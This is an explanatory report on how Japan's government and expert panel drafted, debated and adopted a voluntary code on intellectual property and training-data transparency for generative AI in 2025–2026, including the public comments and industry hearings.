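# How Japan drafted and adopted its intellectual property code for generative AI, 2025–2026

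## The panel, the officials and the law behind the code

The Japanese government adopted its Principles-Code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI on August 25, 2026. The code is voluntary and has no legal force. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet-level body under the prime minister, published it the same day, according to the National Diet Library's *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026). A business that accepts all or part of the code notifies the government and publishes how it trains its generative AI models, what types of data it uses and how it collects that data, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026).

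Generative AI here means any system that produces text, images, programs or other content. The code covers developers, who build such systems and offer them to the public, and providers, who offer public services containing them. It calls both "generative AI businesses". The Cabinet Office's provisional English translation, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, contains three principles. Principle 1 is a request to publish an outline of models, training data, crawlers and measures to protect intellectual property. Principle 2 is a request to tell rights holders in or preparing for legal proceedings whether a given web address was in the training data. Principle 3 is a request to answer a similar question from a user whose AI output resembles existing content.

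### Training data, crawlers and robots.txt

A large language model learns from about 30 trillion words of training data, while a single output runs to a few hundred or a few thousand words, according to Naoaki Okazaki, a computer scientist who develops language models and sits on the government's expert panel. He gave these figures in October 2025, as recorded in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）* (2025), the minutes of the panel's eighth meeting. The same information often appears in several sources, which makes it hard to determine which of them the model used. Principles 2 and 3 concern only whether an address was in the data, not whether it shaped a particular output.

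Much of this material comes from the web, but not every developer runs a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. Okazaki said that his group and many ordinary companies mostly use archives of earlier crawls. Yosuke Okada, who heads the AI company ABEJA, added that developers often receive data in large ready-made sets and cannot realistically trace every item in them. A developer may therefore not have a list of the web pages used to train its model.

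A website can use robots.txt, a file of machine-readable instructions, to tell crawlers what they may collect, but the file cannot enforce those instructions. Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer on the panel, described three complaints about it. Some crawlers ignore the file. Site owners cannot list a crawler in it if the operator has not disclosed the crawler's name. Some operators use one crawler for both search and AI training, so a site cannot refuse the training without also refusing the search engine. Publishing crawler names under Principle 1 would help with undisclosed crawlers but would do little about the other two complaints.

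### What Japanese copyright law allows

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to use works without permission for purposes such as data analysis, as long as they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings that the works express. Training an AI model normally qualifies. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a copyright scholar on the panel, pointed out that the act also gives rights holders no claim to compensation for such use.

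The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, set out the limits of Article 30-4 in guidance on AI and copyright that it finalized on March 15, 2024, after receiving about 25,000 public comments. Keiko Momii, the head of its copyright division, explained the guidance to the panel six days later, in the meeting recorded in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第６回）* (2024). The article does not apply where a developer also intends people to enjoy the works' expression, or where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The Agency's standing example of such harm involves a database sold for data analysis, which a developer who wants the data has to buy.

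The 2024 guidance extended this reasoning to databases that an owner plans to sell later. A robots.txt block, combined with an existing licensing market, could be one sign of such a plan. Some commenters objected that the file alone does not show an intention to sell, and the Agency adjusted its wording. The Agency accepted that businesses find it hard to identify copies from pirate sites in advance, but warned that a business that knowingly trains on them may be liable if infringement results. Creators had wanted the Agency to state plainly that Article 30-4 does not cover such training.

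The ordinary test for infringement applies to outputs. The output must be similar to the earlier work, and its maker must have relied on that work rather than created the output independently. Reliance is hard to prove for a rights holder who cannot see the training data, but the Agency said that a court can infer it from a high degree of similarity, so the rights holder need not always show that the work was in the data. This reduces the need for Principle 2 but probably does not remove it, because knowing what was in the data could still help a claim where the resemblance is looser. The person who generates the output is normally the infringer, but a business can also be responsible if its system produces infringing material very frequently and it does nothing about the problem.

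At the October 2025 meeting, Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, said that in his reading, training on pirated copies or ignoring robots.txt does not by itself necessarily break Japanese copyright law. He argued that outsiders should therefore be able to see whether a business does these things, and that a business that makes false disclosures should suffer for it. Disclosure would then put some pressure on conduct that the law does not clearly forbid.

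Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor, was wary of treating every unauthorized copy online as piracy. He said that much old film, imagery and writing is on the web without permission, and that its owners cannot be traced or do not care. He wanted to keep Article 30-4 and use technical standards to mark the works whose owners do want protection.

### Comply or explain

Under the code's comply-or-explain method, a business either carries out a principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that Kimi Onoda, the minister of state for intellectual property strategy, named Japan's Stewardship Code as a precedent at her press conference on August 25, 2026. The Stewardship Code is a set of voluntary principles on how institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, should monitor and engage with the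 companies whose shares they hold. An investor that accepts the principles publishes its policy and, if it does not follow one of them, explains why.

The analogy is imperfect. An investor gives its explanation largely to clients, who can take their money elsewhere if they find it weak. A novelist or newspaper whose work is in a training set is often not a customer of the AI business and has less leverage over it. The drafters of the AI code still expected the market to reward businesses with good practices, and they also addressed the explanations to users, who can choose another service.

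### The headquarters, the secretariat and the panel

Three bodies took part. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters decides the government's annual intellectual property plan. The prime minister chairs it, and all the other cabinet ministers are members. Its January 2026 membership list also includes outside experts (知的財産戦略本部, 2026). The Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office (the secretariat) wrote the drafts of the code and receives businesses' notifications.

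The secretariat also set up the expert panel on intellectual property rights in the era of AI. Its founding paper, the Cabinet Office's *「AI 時代の知的財産権検討会」の開催について* (2023), provides for members from private business, AI and law, and normally allows the public to follow meetings after registering. The panel discusses what the secretariat puts before it and has no power to make rules.

Toshiya Watanabe, a vice president of the Institute of Science Tokyo, chairs the panel and is one of the outside experts at the headquarters. The other members come mostly from law and Japanese companies. The table combines the Cabinet Office's first-round member list, *「ＡＩ時代の知的財産権検討会」委員一覧*, with the minutes of October 2025.

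| Member | Profession |
|---|---|
| Toshiya Watanabe (chair) | University vice president |
| Tatsuhiro Ueno | Law professor, Waseda University |
| Naoaki Okazaki | Computer scientist, Institute of Science Tokyo |
| Atsushi Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto |
| Yosuke Okada | Chief executive of ABEJA, an AI company |
| Koji Okumura | Law professor, Keio University |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President of Cork, an agency for creators |
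| Kiyoshi Shin | Professor at Digital Hollywood University; head of AI Frog Interactive |
| Toshiko Takenaka | Law professor, University of Washington and Keio University |
| Yoshiyuki Tamura | Law professor, University of Tokyo |
| Taro Nakahara | Professor of civil law, University of Tokyo |
| Kensaku Fukui | Lawyer, Kotto Dori law office |
| Masaaki Fukuda | Executive at Preferred Networks, an AI company |

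Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, was on the first-round list, but the October 2025 minutes don't list her among the speakers or the absentees. Taro Nakahara joined at that meeting and introduced himself as a specialist in tort law with no expertise in AI or intellectual property. No member's affiliation is with a foreign AI company or an association of rights holders, so the panel heard from those groups mainly as outsiders.

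Two officials ran the drafting. Director-General Nakahara heads the secretariat, and Counsellor Fukuda, who works under him, opened the meetings and presented the drafts. Each shares a surname with a panel member but is a different person. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), the minutes of the August 18, 2026 meeting, records both members as absent and both officials as speaking. Two panel members are named Okada. They tended to approach the code differently, one as a lawyer concerned with whether disclosure would work and the other as a developer who would have to make the disclosures.

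### The first round and its interim report

The panel met seven times from October 4, 2023, to April 22, 2024. Its task was to examine the concerns that generative AI raised for intellectual property and to consider legal rules, technology and payment to creators as responses. It also considered inventions made with the help of AI.

The resulting interim report combined law, technology and contracts. In the outline that the secretariat presented in March 2024, law determines which uses need permission, and technology lets owners block crawlers or label AI output. Contracts bring in money, since a developer may pay for clean, well-organized data even where Article 30-4 would let it use a rougher version for free. The three also support one another. For example, getting around a technical barrier such as a password wall may break the law on unauthorized computer access, and a license to train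 on an archive is worth little if the archive has already leaked.

The panel favored contracts over a statutory payment scheme, which it considered doubtful in theory and hard to run. But few people knew what a fair contract looked like. Fukui told the March 2024 meeting about press reports that OpenAI had offered news publishers roughly 1 to 5 million dollars a year. He said it was unclear exactly what the money would buy, so a publisher had no good way to judge the offer. He guessed that the company could train on the material for a period and then keep using the model indefinitely.

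The secretariat presented its proposed steps for developers, providers, users and rights holders as reference examples, which each group would adapt to its own situation. Taro Nakahara, who read the finished report as a newcomer in October 2025, noted how often it said "it is expected that" and suggested that the panel could now make more active proposals. His criticism seems fair, because the report explained well how the three tools could work together but left open who would make the parties use them.

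### The 2025 act

Parliament enacted the AI promotion act (Act No. 53) in May 2025. The act's main purpose is to encourage AI research and the practical use of AI. But Article 3, which sets out its basic principles, lists copyright infringement among the harms that improper development or use of AI could encourage, and calls for measures such as ensuring transparency in AI development and use.

The act leaves the details to a national plan and guidelines. In *日本の最新の科学技術政策*, a set of slides from his time as science minister, Minoru Kiuchi (城内, 2025) described the intended policy, under which the state would draw up guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's framework for advanced AI, and businesses would cooperate. The government would gather information and offer guidance and advice.

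When the panel resumed in October 2025, Director-General Nakahara called transparency that would help protect and use intellectual property an urgent task under the act. He said the secretariat was considering something like a guideline to accompany the act's implementation. He also cited the government's intellectual property plan of June 2025, which said that Japanese companies lagged behind foreign ones in using generative AI at work, and that one reason for their hesitation was that AI businesses disclosed too little for users to judge the risk of a lawsuit. Disclosure was therefore meant to encourage the use of AI as well as to protect creators.

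It is unclear how firmly the code is based on the act. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, asked the government to state which article the code relied on in its *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026). The final text names none. It draws on "the spirit of" the act, which explains why the government wrote a code on transparency but does not make the code's requests duties under the act.

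### Timeline

- **October 4, 2023:** The panel holds its first meeting.
- **March 15, 2024:** The Agency for Cultural Affairs finalizes its guidance on AI and copyright.
- **April 22, 2024:** The panel discusses its draft interim report at the seventh and last meeting of the first round.
- **May 2025:** Parliament enacts Act No. 53.
- **October 24, 2025:** The panel resumes.
- **December 12, 2025:** The secretariat presents the first draft of the code at the tenth meeting, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025).
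- **December 26, 2025, to January 26, 2026:** The secretariat takes public comments on the consultation draft.
- **April 21, 2026:** The panel hears from industry and rights holders' associations at the eleventh meeting, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026).
- **August 18, 2026:** The panel broadly approves the August draft.
- **August 25, 2026:** The government adopts the final code.
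- **October 26, 2026:** The secretariat begins accepting notifications from businesses.

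## How the first draft was written, October to December 2025

The secretariat went from a list of open questions to a complete draft code in seven weeks. The panel met three times in that period, on October 24, November 17 and December 12, 2025. Most members accepted that AI businesses should disclose more, but they disagreed on whether a voluntary text could make foreign companies do so. That disagreement had little effect on the draft. The changes the secretariat made before publishing the consultation draft on December 26 mostly addressed narrower complaints about how the requests for information would work.

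### The 2025 plan and the October meeting

The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters adopted the Intellectual Property Promotion Plan 2025 on June 3, 2025, six days after parliament passed the AI act, according to Japio, a Japanese patent information organization. The plan is largely about competitiveness. The Cabinet Office's overview, *「知的財産推進計画2025」（概要）* (2025), begins with Japan's rank of 13th in the Global Innovation Index, behind South Korea and China. It proposes using Japanese technology and content to earn more at home and abroad.

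According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Director-General Nakahara described the plan's tasks for AI at the October meeting. The government was to encourage AI businesses to disclose information voluntarily, for example through its existing AI Guidelines for Business. It was also to secure transparency when implementing the AI act, and to approach other countries about it. Nakahara mentioned no instruction to write a separate code, and the idea of a new guideline seems to have come from the secretariat.

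The secretariat gave members a one-page list of questions about disclosure and related measures, such as labels on AI output and technology to screen out pirated material. It also asked how law, technology and contracts could bring payment to data owners, and what future the panel should assume for AI and data. The first draft, however, contains nothing on payment. Yohei Sadoshima, who was absent, had suggested in a comment passed on by the secretariat that the government begin with a simple payment scheme and improve the tracing of data afterwards.

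Koji Okumura's answer probably did the most to shape the draft. He thought the panel's first round had been about letting people develop AI safely, and that the second should be about letting them use it safely. He argued that businesses would disclose as little as they could if the government presented disclosure as a source of evidence for lawsuits. They would more readily accept disclosure meant to reassure their own users, he said, and rights holders could still use the information.

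Okumura also wanted Japan's requests to be a meaningful subset of the EU's. The EU AI Act's code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their transparency and copyright duties. If the two sets of requests were incompatible, a Japanese start-up that later expanded to Europe would have to do the work twice.

Other members were more concerned with how much disclosure to ask for. Yoshiyuki Tamura thought that purely formal disclosure would be pointless and complete disclosure far too expensive. Yosuke Okada suggested a matrix of the stages of training and generation, showing where businesses should disclose information. He said that large companies often do not act until they are sure a step is safe, so clear lists of what is acceptable would help them adopt AI. In a written opinion, Toshiko Takenaka described engineers' growing wish to leave the United States as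 a rare chance for Japan. She warned against overburdening developers and wanted providers and users to share the duty to explain.

The members had in mind the recent case of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which had produced well-known Japanese characters. OpenAI had offered owners a way to opt out afterwards. Masaaki Fukuda, whose company develops AI, wondered whether Japanese developers had held their country back by being more careful. He often spoke with foreign companies and had never heard one mention Japan's guidelines. Toshiya Watanabe, the chair, doubted that the existing guidelines could spread because they had become so bulky, and he raised the possibility of combining principles with training instead. The secretariat later chose a short code of principles, which fits his remark.

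### A guideline or a law

The panel discussed the guideline at its ninth meeting, held online on November 17. The Cabinet Office summary gives members' opinions without their names. By the time of the meeting, the secretariat had a proposal that drew on the EU's rules and used a "comply or explain" approach. The secretariat expected companies that already followed the EU law to follow a Japanese guideline as well.

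Few members shared this confidence. Most predicted that foreign businesses would ignore the guideline or comply only on the surface, while Japanese ones would follow it out of habit and put themselves at a disadvantage. Developers who obey robots.txt were already at a similar disadvantage because they collect less training data than those who ignore it. A listed company that neglects a corporate governance code can in the worst case lose its listing, but one member saw no comparable penalty for an AI business.

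Some members therefore wanted firmer measures. One proposed changing the copyright rules so that AI developers would have to respect paywalls and robots.txt, as search engines already do. Okumura had argued for a version of this in October. Article 47-5 of the Copyright Act lets search and data-analysis services show small parts of works, and the rules under it already require search engines to obey robots.txt. Okumura wanted the government to issue a cabinet order extending that requirement to data analysis. The order would not change Article 30-4, which covers most AI training, but he expected cautious developers to obey robots.txt anyway, because they rely on Article 47-5 as a fallback. Tamura and Kensaku Fukui supported the idea.

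Another member opposed any opt-out from training, arguing that Japan had chosen a broader copyright exception than the EU's to attract AI development and that an opt-out would partly undo that choice.

Under the AI act, the government could also issue guidance to foreign companies that refused to commit to transparency, or publish their names. Members from AI companies were more interested in rewards, such as extra points in public tenders. One member wanted the authorities to be able to act against infringement even if the copyright owner had not sued, because many Japanese game and animation companies have only a few legal staff and little experience of litigation. A member from an AI company opposed any transparency rule, arguing that disclosure could damage competitiveness and security.

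The panel kept the voluntary guideline largely because Japan's AI act has no penalties comparable to the EU's. One member pointed out that the EU's disclosure duties come from its AI Act, which backs them with fines, and not from copyright law. The panel could not add penalties to Japan's act, so it made more sense to work out what the act's general provisions on transparency and respect for rights meant in practice. Users could then avoid businesses that did not cooperate.

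Other members treated the guideline as a first step. It would at least show which businesses responded, and a poor record could later justify legislation. This seems the better argument for a voluntary text, because it does not depend on everyone complying. But someone would have to look at what businesses publish, and the secretariat soon ruled out doing that itself.

The discussion ended with strong doubts about whether a guideline was the right measure if foreign businesses would not respond. The secretariat still returned with a full draft less than four weeks later.

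### The structure of the first draft

The first draft of December 12 had a general part and a part setting out the principles. Its title referred to the appropriate use of "AI", not generative AI. Its stated purpose was to balance progress in AI with the protection of intellectual property, to give rights holders and users a safe environment. It cited the EU AI Act as a model for measures on transparency and copyright, and Japan's Stewardship Code as a model for the "comply or explain" approach.

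The draft also applied to foreign developers and providers if their services were available in Japan. It excluded systems built on one client's data for use only by that client. A business that accepted the principles would review its published information every year. The secretariat would list the businesses that notified it but would not check their notifications or answer third parties' questions about them.

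Under Principle 1, a business would publish an outline of its models, its training data and crawlers, and how it kept its decisions traceable. It would also report on nine measures to protect intellectual property, including avoiding pirate sites and keeping training logs.

Principle 2 was much broader in the first draft than in the final code. A person in or preparing for legal proceedings could request details of anything covered by Principle 1 except the information on models. The business would also give its opinion on the matter. The person had to explain the purpose of the request and pledge not to use the answer for anything else.

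Users asking under Principle 3 had to supply the address of the similar content, their output, the prompt and what they wanted to use the output for. They did not have to make a pledge. To prevent abuse of either principle, a business could charge a fee or limit requests, for example to five items at a time and one request a week.

The first draft included an exception, absent from the final code, for developers that relied on open-source software. If such a developer could neither disclose an item nor explain why not, it could state that it used open-source software and give the license details. Members had pointed out in November that the EU also treats open-source projects more leniently.

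Other businesses that chose to explain had to give real reasons. A business with no system for answering requests had to say when it would have one. Citing a clause in its terms of use was not enough on its own.

### The panel's response on December 12

Nobody opposed taking the draft to public comment. Sadoshima strongly supported the code, and Taro Nakahara thought its requests were basic enough to apply to businesses of any size. Kiyoshi Shin, who had worried about start-ups, was largely satisfied with the allowances for cost and open-source software. He asked for sample disclosures from companies of different sizes, so that small businesses could find an example from a company like theirs. Tatsuhiro Ueno said the secretariat had already adjusted some wording after briefing him. He wanted the text to stay flexible because Japanese companies tend to overreact to such documents.

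According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the discussion returned to foreign businesses. Fukui called the code doubly voluntary because a business could decline to accept it, or accept it and then explain why it was not complying. He said more than twenty companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed the EU's code of practice because the law behind it allowed fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales. Even so, Meta and Apple had not signed. He wanted a way to give foreign businesses a reason to follow the Japanese code, as well as minimum legal duties on robots.txt and transparency.

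Takenaka shared his fear of unfairness but disagreed with his remedy. She argued that foreign companies may accept strict rules to stay in the large European market, but Japan's market is shrinking and they could go elsewhere. Japanese manufacturers would then also lose partners for AI in machines and robots. She preferred light rules for training and strict action against infringing output.

News of a large licensing deal between Disney and OpenAI had broken that day. To Sadoshima, it showed that Japanese entertainment lacked a company big enough to bargain with an AI platform. Fukui added that Disney could also threaten to sue. Okumura was more interested in the customers, who would be able to make videos with Disney characters without fear of a lawsuit. He supported a non-coercive code because he thought it could also help people use AI with confidence.

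Yosuke Okada objected most strongly, saying that AI businesses would find it very hard to follow the draft as written and that any part stricter than the EU's rules would have almost no effect. He cited copyright policies, which some companies have but few publish. He also wanted the code to limit disclosure of some technical information to business partners under confidentiality agreements, as he said the EU does.

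Masaaki Fukuda supported the aims but feared that detailed disclosures would reveal data strategies or help attackers. His company could probably handle the requests, but a ten-person start-up could not if it had to assign two people to answering them.

Director-General Nakahara replied that disclosure need not be a disadvantage, because a business could win customers by earning their trust. He believed the draft was narrower and more reasonable than the EU's rules, so companies that had signed up in Europe should not find it difficult. He also said he knew of quite a few companies with copyright policies, which did not really answer Yosuke Okada's complaint about publishing them. Nakahara added that doing nothing was not an option, given how many people had raised copyright infringement in an earlier public comment on AI policy. He promised to talk to foreign businesses and regulators but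 offered no new mechanism.

The members who examined Principles 2 and 3 in detail had more success. Atsushi Okada, speaking as a lawyer, doubted that a business would promise in advance to give details to someone about to sue it, since deciding what to disclose to an opponent is part of litigation strategy. Taro Nakahara asked whether a business could refuse for that reason, and how the request related to the rules on evidence in civil procedure. Okumura wanted an explicit statement that businesses could decline such requests. He warned that a start-up without a legal department might make a partial disclosure that worsened the dispute. He also asked for clarification that a business need only report that it kept training logs, not hand them over.

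Atsushi Okada also noticed a way around Principle 2. A rights holder could use the AI service to generate something similar to its own work, then ask under Principle 3 as a user, without a pledge or any proof of legal proceedings. Okumura and Tamura agreed that the two principles were inconsistent. Atsushi Okada and Tamura also objected to the figures for limiting requests. A rights holder with many affected works might reasonably ask about more than five items, and readers could equally take the figures to mean that anyone who stayed within them was not abusing the process.

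Naoaki Okazaki said the draft seemed to be written for generative AI, although it applied to every kind of AI offered to the public. Companies also sell AI for online shopping or for managing financial risk, and many of these systems use no crawler, so their makers would not know what to do with a request about robots.txt. He added that generative models currently have similar architectures and compete mainly through their data, but that other kinds of AI had competed through their design. An architecture that a business could describe now might later become a trade secret.

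Watanabe proposed that the secretariat revise the wording and explain the changes individually to the members who had raised concerns. The panel left the final wording to him and did not meet again before the public comment period.

### What changed by December 26

The consultation draft appeared two weeks later with the Cabinet Office's provisional English translation, *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency for the appropriate use*. The table lists the main changes and the members who raised each point on December 12.

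| Part of the text | First draft | Consultation draft | Raised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI | Generative AI | Okazaki |
| Information available under Principle 2 | Details of Principle 1 items other than models, plus the business's opinion | Whether the training data included a given web address or similar information | Atsushi Okada, Okumura, Taro Nakahara |
| Pledge under Principle 3 | None | No use of the answer in legal proceedings | Atsushi Okada, Okumura, Tamura |
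| Limits on requests | Five items at a time, one request a week, as an example | A limit within a reasonable period, without figures | Atsushi Okada, Tamura |
| Technology to prevent infringing output | No qualification | "To the extent possible" | Okumura |

Okazaki was the only member on December 12 to object that the draft fitted only generative AI, so his objection probably led to the new title and definitions. He had asked the secretariat to hear from the businesses affected, but had not proposed a new definition. Atsushi Okada had suggested a different limit, starting with the AI systems or businesses that have the most influence on society. The new wording excluded the shopping and finance systems that Okazaki had described, unless they used generative AI. It did not resolve his concern about trade secrets, because Principle 1 still included architecture.

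The cut to Principle 2 was larger than the change of title. Under the first draft, a newspaper could have asked a business which crawlers it had used and whether they had respected the newspaper's paywall. The secretariat deleted that example, leaving essentially a yes-or-no question about an address. A provider that could not answer would name the developer of its model instead. The cut also settled Okumura's question about logs, since nobody could now use Principle 2 to ask for them.

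With the new pledge, rights holders could no longer easily use Principle 3 to get around Principle 2. But a user who learned that a similar work was in the training data could not use the answer in court, even if the work's owner later sued.

The secretariat made only some of the requested changes on litigation. It advised businesses to consider in advance how they would respond if they became a party to a case, and it listed the existing ways of obtaining evidence after a lawsuit begins. Okumura had wanted it to add that businesses could refuse an opponent's request, but it did not. It also left out wording Taro Nakahara had requested to keep open the possibility of future legislation. Businesses still had to publish a summary of their principles for protecting intellectual property, despite Yosuke Okada's objection.

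The consultation draft came with sample disclosures in Japanese and English, according to the Cabinet Office minutes of April 2026. Several members had asked for examples so that businesses could judge how much detail to give. The secretariat also ended the draft with a list of matters for further consideration: the items to disclose, the level of detail, the status of Principles 2 and 3, the treatment of start-ups, and ways to publicise the code and encourage businesses, including those based abroad, to follow it.

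## The public comment and the April 2026 hearings

The secretariat took comments on the consultation draft and its sample disclosures from December 26, 2025, to January 26, 2026. It received 2,161 submissions, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. Both figures include duplicates, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the main comments. The Agency for Cultural Affairs had received more than ten times as many comments on its guidance about AI and copyright two years earlier. The panel did not discuss the new comments until April 21.

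### How the secretariat handled the comments

The summary is 31 pages of short statements, grouped by the part of the code they concern. Counsellor Fukuda told the panel that the secretariat had edited the comments to make their point clear, so the statements are not quotations. They also don't include names or counts. The summary therefore gives a good idea of the range of opinion, but not of how many people held each view or whether most commenters supported the code.

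A few statements can still be matched to their likely authors. One is a request to let businesses use existing reports instead of creating a new format. The Japan Association of New Economy had made this request, arguing that listed companies already disclose a good deal in their corporate governance and securities reports. Another repeats, almost word for word, a demand the anti-piracy body CODA made at the April hearing. Organisations probably supplied a larger share of the summary than of the submissions.

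Other statements seem to come from individual creators. One described artists closing their social media accounts or deleting posts to keep their work out of training data. Another described people generating close imitations of a particular illustrator's work to damage the illustrator's reputation. The commenter wrote that an individual can afford only limited legal help against this.

Businesses were divided. Some warned that the code would discourage start-ups, or lead foreign companies to avoid Japan and leave its people without the most advanced services. But the summary also includes the view that businesses could manage most of the disclosures at the level of detail in the secretariat's samples. This weakens the claim that Principle 1 was unworkable, but doesn't address the objections to Principles 2 and 3.

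In April, Counsellor Fukuda said the secretariat would prepare replies to the comments and amendments to the draft after the hearings and bring both to a later meeting. On August 18 he presented the amendments and cited the comments to explain some of them. For example, the secretariat deleted the exception for open-source software because both businesses and rights holders had questioned it. The Cabinet Office minutes of that meeting contain no itemised replies, and the National Diet Library's notice of the final code lists only the code and the sample disclosures. It is unclear whether the secretariat published replies elsewhere.

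### The two hearings

The panel heard four groups on April 21 and five on April 23, in two-hour meetings. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026) records the second meeting. Kensaku Fukui, who had argued for minimum legal duties in December, could stay for only the first half hour of each meeting. Four members missed the second meeting, and Koji Okumura could only listen to its first hour.

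| Group | Overall stance | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association | Supports the code and wants it soon | Government pressure on foreign businesses, then legislation if they do not improve |
| CODA, an anti-piracy body | Supports the code | Answers on whether a work was in the training data, not only a web address |
| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | Supports transparency but has serious concerns about the draft | Deletion of Principles 2 and 3 |
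| Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) | Supports the aims and the voluntary approach but doubts much of the detail | A gradual start with Principle 1 for developers, and protection of trade secrets |
| Book, magazine and digital publishers | Support the code | Licences for training, and no deletion of Principles 2 and 3 |
| Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association | Supports the code with amendments | Publication of the steps businesses take to prevent infringing output |
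| Recording Industry Association of Japan | Supports the code | More detailed disclosure and a later check on whether it works |
| JEITA, the electronics industry association | Wants the draft reconsidered | Requests in proportion to the risk of infringement |
| 11 AI start-ups, represented by ABEJA | Oppose much of the draft | Use of existing disclosure frameworks and court procedures |

Rights holders and technology companies were split, as expected, but JIPA did not fit neatly on either side because its members include AI businesses, users of AI and content companies. A member company would usually have presented the association's opinion, but the members disagreed enough that its executive director, who shares the surname Ueno with a panel member, did so instead. In his slides, 上野 (2026), *生成AIプリンシプル・コード案に対するJIPA意見概要*, he called for careful consensus-building instead of haste. He also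 asked for public bodies to collect and share information on pirate sites so that AI businesses could avoid them, which would help rights holders.

JIPA had trouble turning its general worries into specific objections. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, asked which items in Principle 1 contributed to transparency, and JIPA replied that it had not worked this out. Okumura then asked whether even the secretariat's samples would reveal trade secrets. JIPA said that a model's architecture and design specifications often would, but that it had no agreed list of examples.

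The newspaper association explained more clearly how it would use the information. The Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei newspapers had sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, and the association said that preparing the lawsuits had taken a great deal of time and staff. It said that many other businesses looked suspicious but its members could not investigate them all, and that disclosure under the code would help them decide which cases to pursue. This partly answers the objection that courts already have ways to obtain evidence, because much of the work comes before a newspaper knows whom to sue.

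The book and magazine publishers said the small number of lawsuits did not mean there were few disputes, since many creators had given up because they could not afford to go to court alone. They also wanted AI developers to share liability with the user who typed the prompt. ABEJA took nearly the opposite view. Its lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, compared generative AI to a photocopier, whose maker is not normally responsible for what people copy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a photocopier needs the original, whereas an AI model whose developer trained it on pictures of a well-known character can produce that character from a description.

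The broadcasters had concerns beyond copyright. They depend on advertising, so they lose money when people read an AI answer instead of visiting the source. They also described fake disaster footage, including a video of cracks in the Tottori sand dunes after an earthquake, which broadcasters and local officials had to correct. The recording industry wanted the code to also cover related rights, such as performers' control over the commercial use of their names and likenesses. These requests would have expanded the code well beyond its original purpose.

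JEITA showed its slides only to panel members, because they described its members' business in detail. According to the minutes, it mainly objected that the draft treated all generative AI alike, including systems that companies train on their own or their clients' data with permission. Atsushi Okada suggested that such a company could use the code to advertise its low risk. JEITA replied that the company would still have to pay for the disclosures, and that companies could already publish such information voluntarily under the government's AI Guidelines for Business.

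### CODA's talks with OpenAI over Sora 2

The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which attended the hearing, had recently dealt with a foreign AI company, OpenAI. After OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, CODA found many videos that closely resembled Japanese works. On October 27, it asked OpenAI to stop training on CODA members' content without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints (CODA, *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出*, 2025).

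CODA argued that OpenAI's offer to let owners opt out was not enough in Japan, where using a work generally requires prior permission and a business cannot escape liability by offering to stop afterwards. It also argued that the copying done during training could itself infringe copyright if a service reproduced particular works. This argument concerns the limits of Article 30-4 and is less certain than the claim about outputs.

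At the April 21 hearing, CODA's representative, Goto, described the tests behind the complaint. Typing "Doraemon" did not produce the famous cartoon cat, but the testers could get it as often as they liked by rewording the prompt. The results varied greatly over time. CODA had also consulted lawyers in Japan, who thought OpenAI probably could not rely on fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. CODA used this advice in its talks with the company.

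Goto compared the talks to a Little League team playing a Major League team, and expected American developers to soon refuse to negotiate at all. He wanted the government to adopt the code quickly and put pressure on foreign companies itself. Panel member Tatsuhiro Ueno said that Japanese copyright law may not apply if a company trains its model outside Japan, whatever the Agency for Cultural Affairs says about Article 30-4.

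OpenAI told CODA on March 27, 2026, that it would discontinue Sora 2, both the app and the interface for other developers. CODA's *OpenAI 社から「Sora2」サービス終了に関する報告を受領* (2026) called the closure a milestone in CODA's efforts but did not claim the talks had caused the decision. Other companies were already starting similar services, so CODA planned a survey of generative AI under a contract with the economy ministry.

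The case supports CODA's point about bargaining power better than its point about disclosure. CODA could collect similar videos without seeing any training data, but it lacked a way to make OpenAI act on them. A voluntary code would add only a little pressure. Disclosure would matter more to a small creator who finds a looser resemblance and has to show that the AI business used the work.

### Was the draft stricter than the EU AI Act?

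The secretariat had cited the EU AI Act as a model and told the panel in December that its own draft was narrower and more reasonable. Public commenters disagreed about how the two compared. One praised the draft for aligning with the EU, saying this meant Japan would not be at a disadvantage. Another said the draft contained requirements stricter than the EU's and would overburden businesses.

Yosuke Okada asked all the groups whether they found the draft stricter or looser than the EU act. As he had in December, he doubted that requests stricter than Europe's would work, especially with foreign companies that had no office in Japan. One of the answers came from the lawyer for ABEJA, the company Okada heads.

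On April 21 the newspaper association said that the draft could not simply be compared with the EU act, which was stricter because it had penalties, while the Japanese draft also applied to start-ups. CODA thought countries would naturally use different methods, and that Japan should begin with the code and legislate if it ran into problems. JIPA found the draft stricter in some respects, because businesses would have to disclose more, and to a wider audience, and because the requests did not vary with the risk or with the computing power used to train a model. BSA agreed that the audience would be wider, and added that the draft's suggested link to public procurement would put businesses that did not comply at a serious disadvantage.

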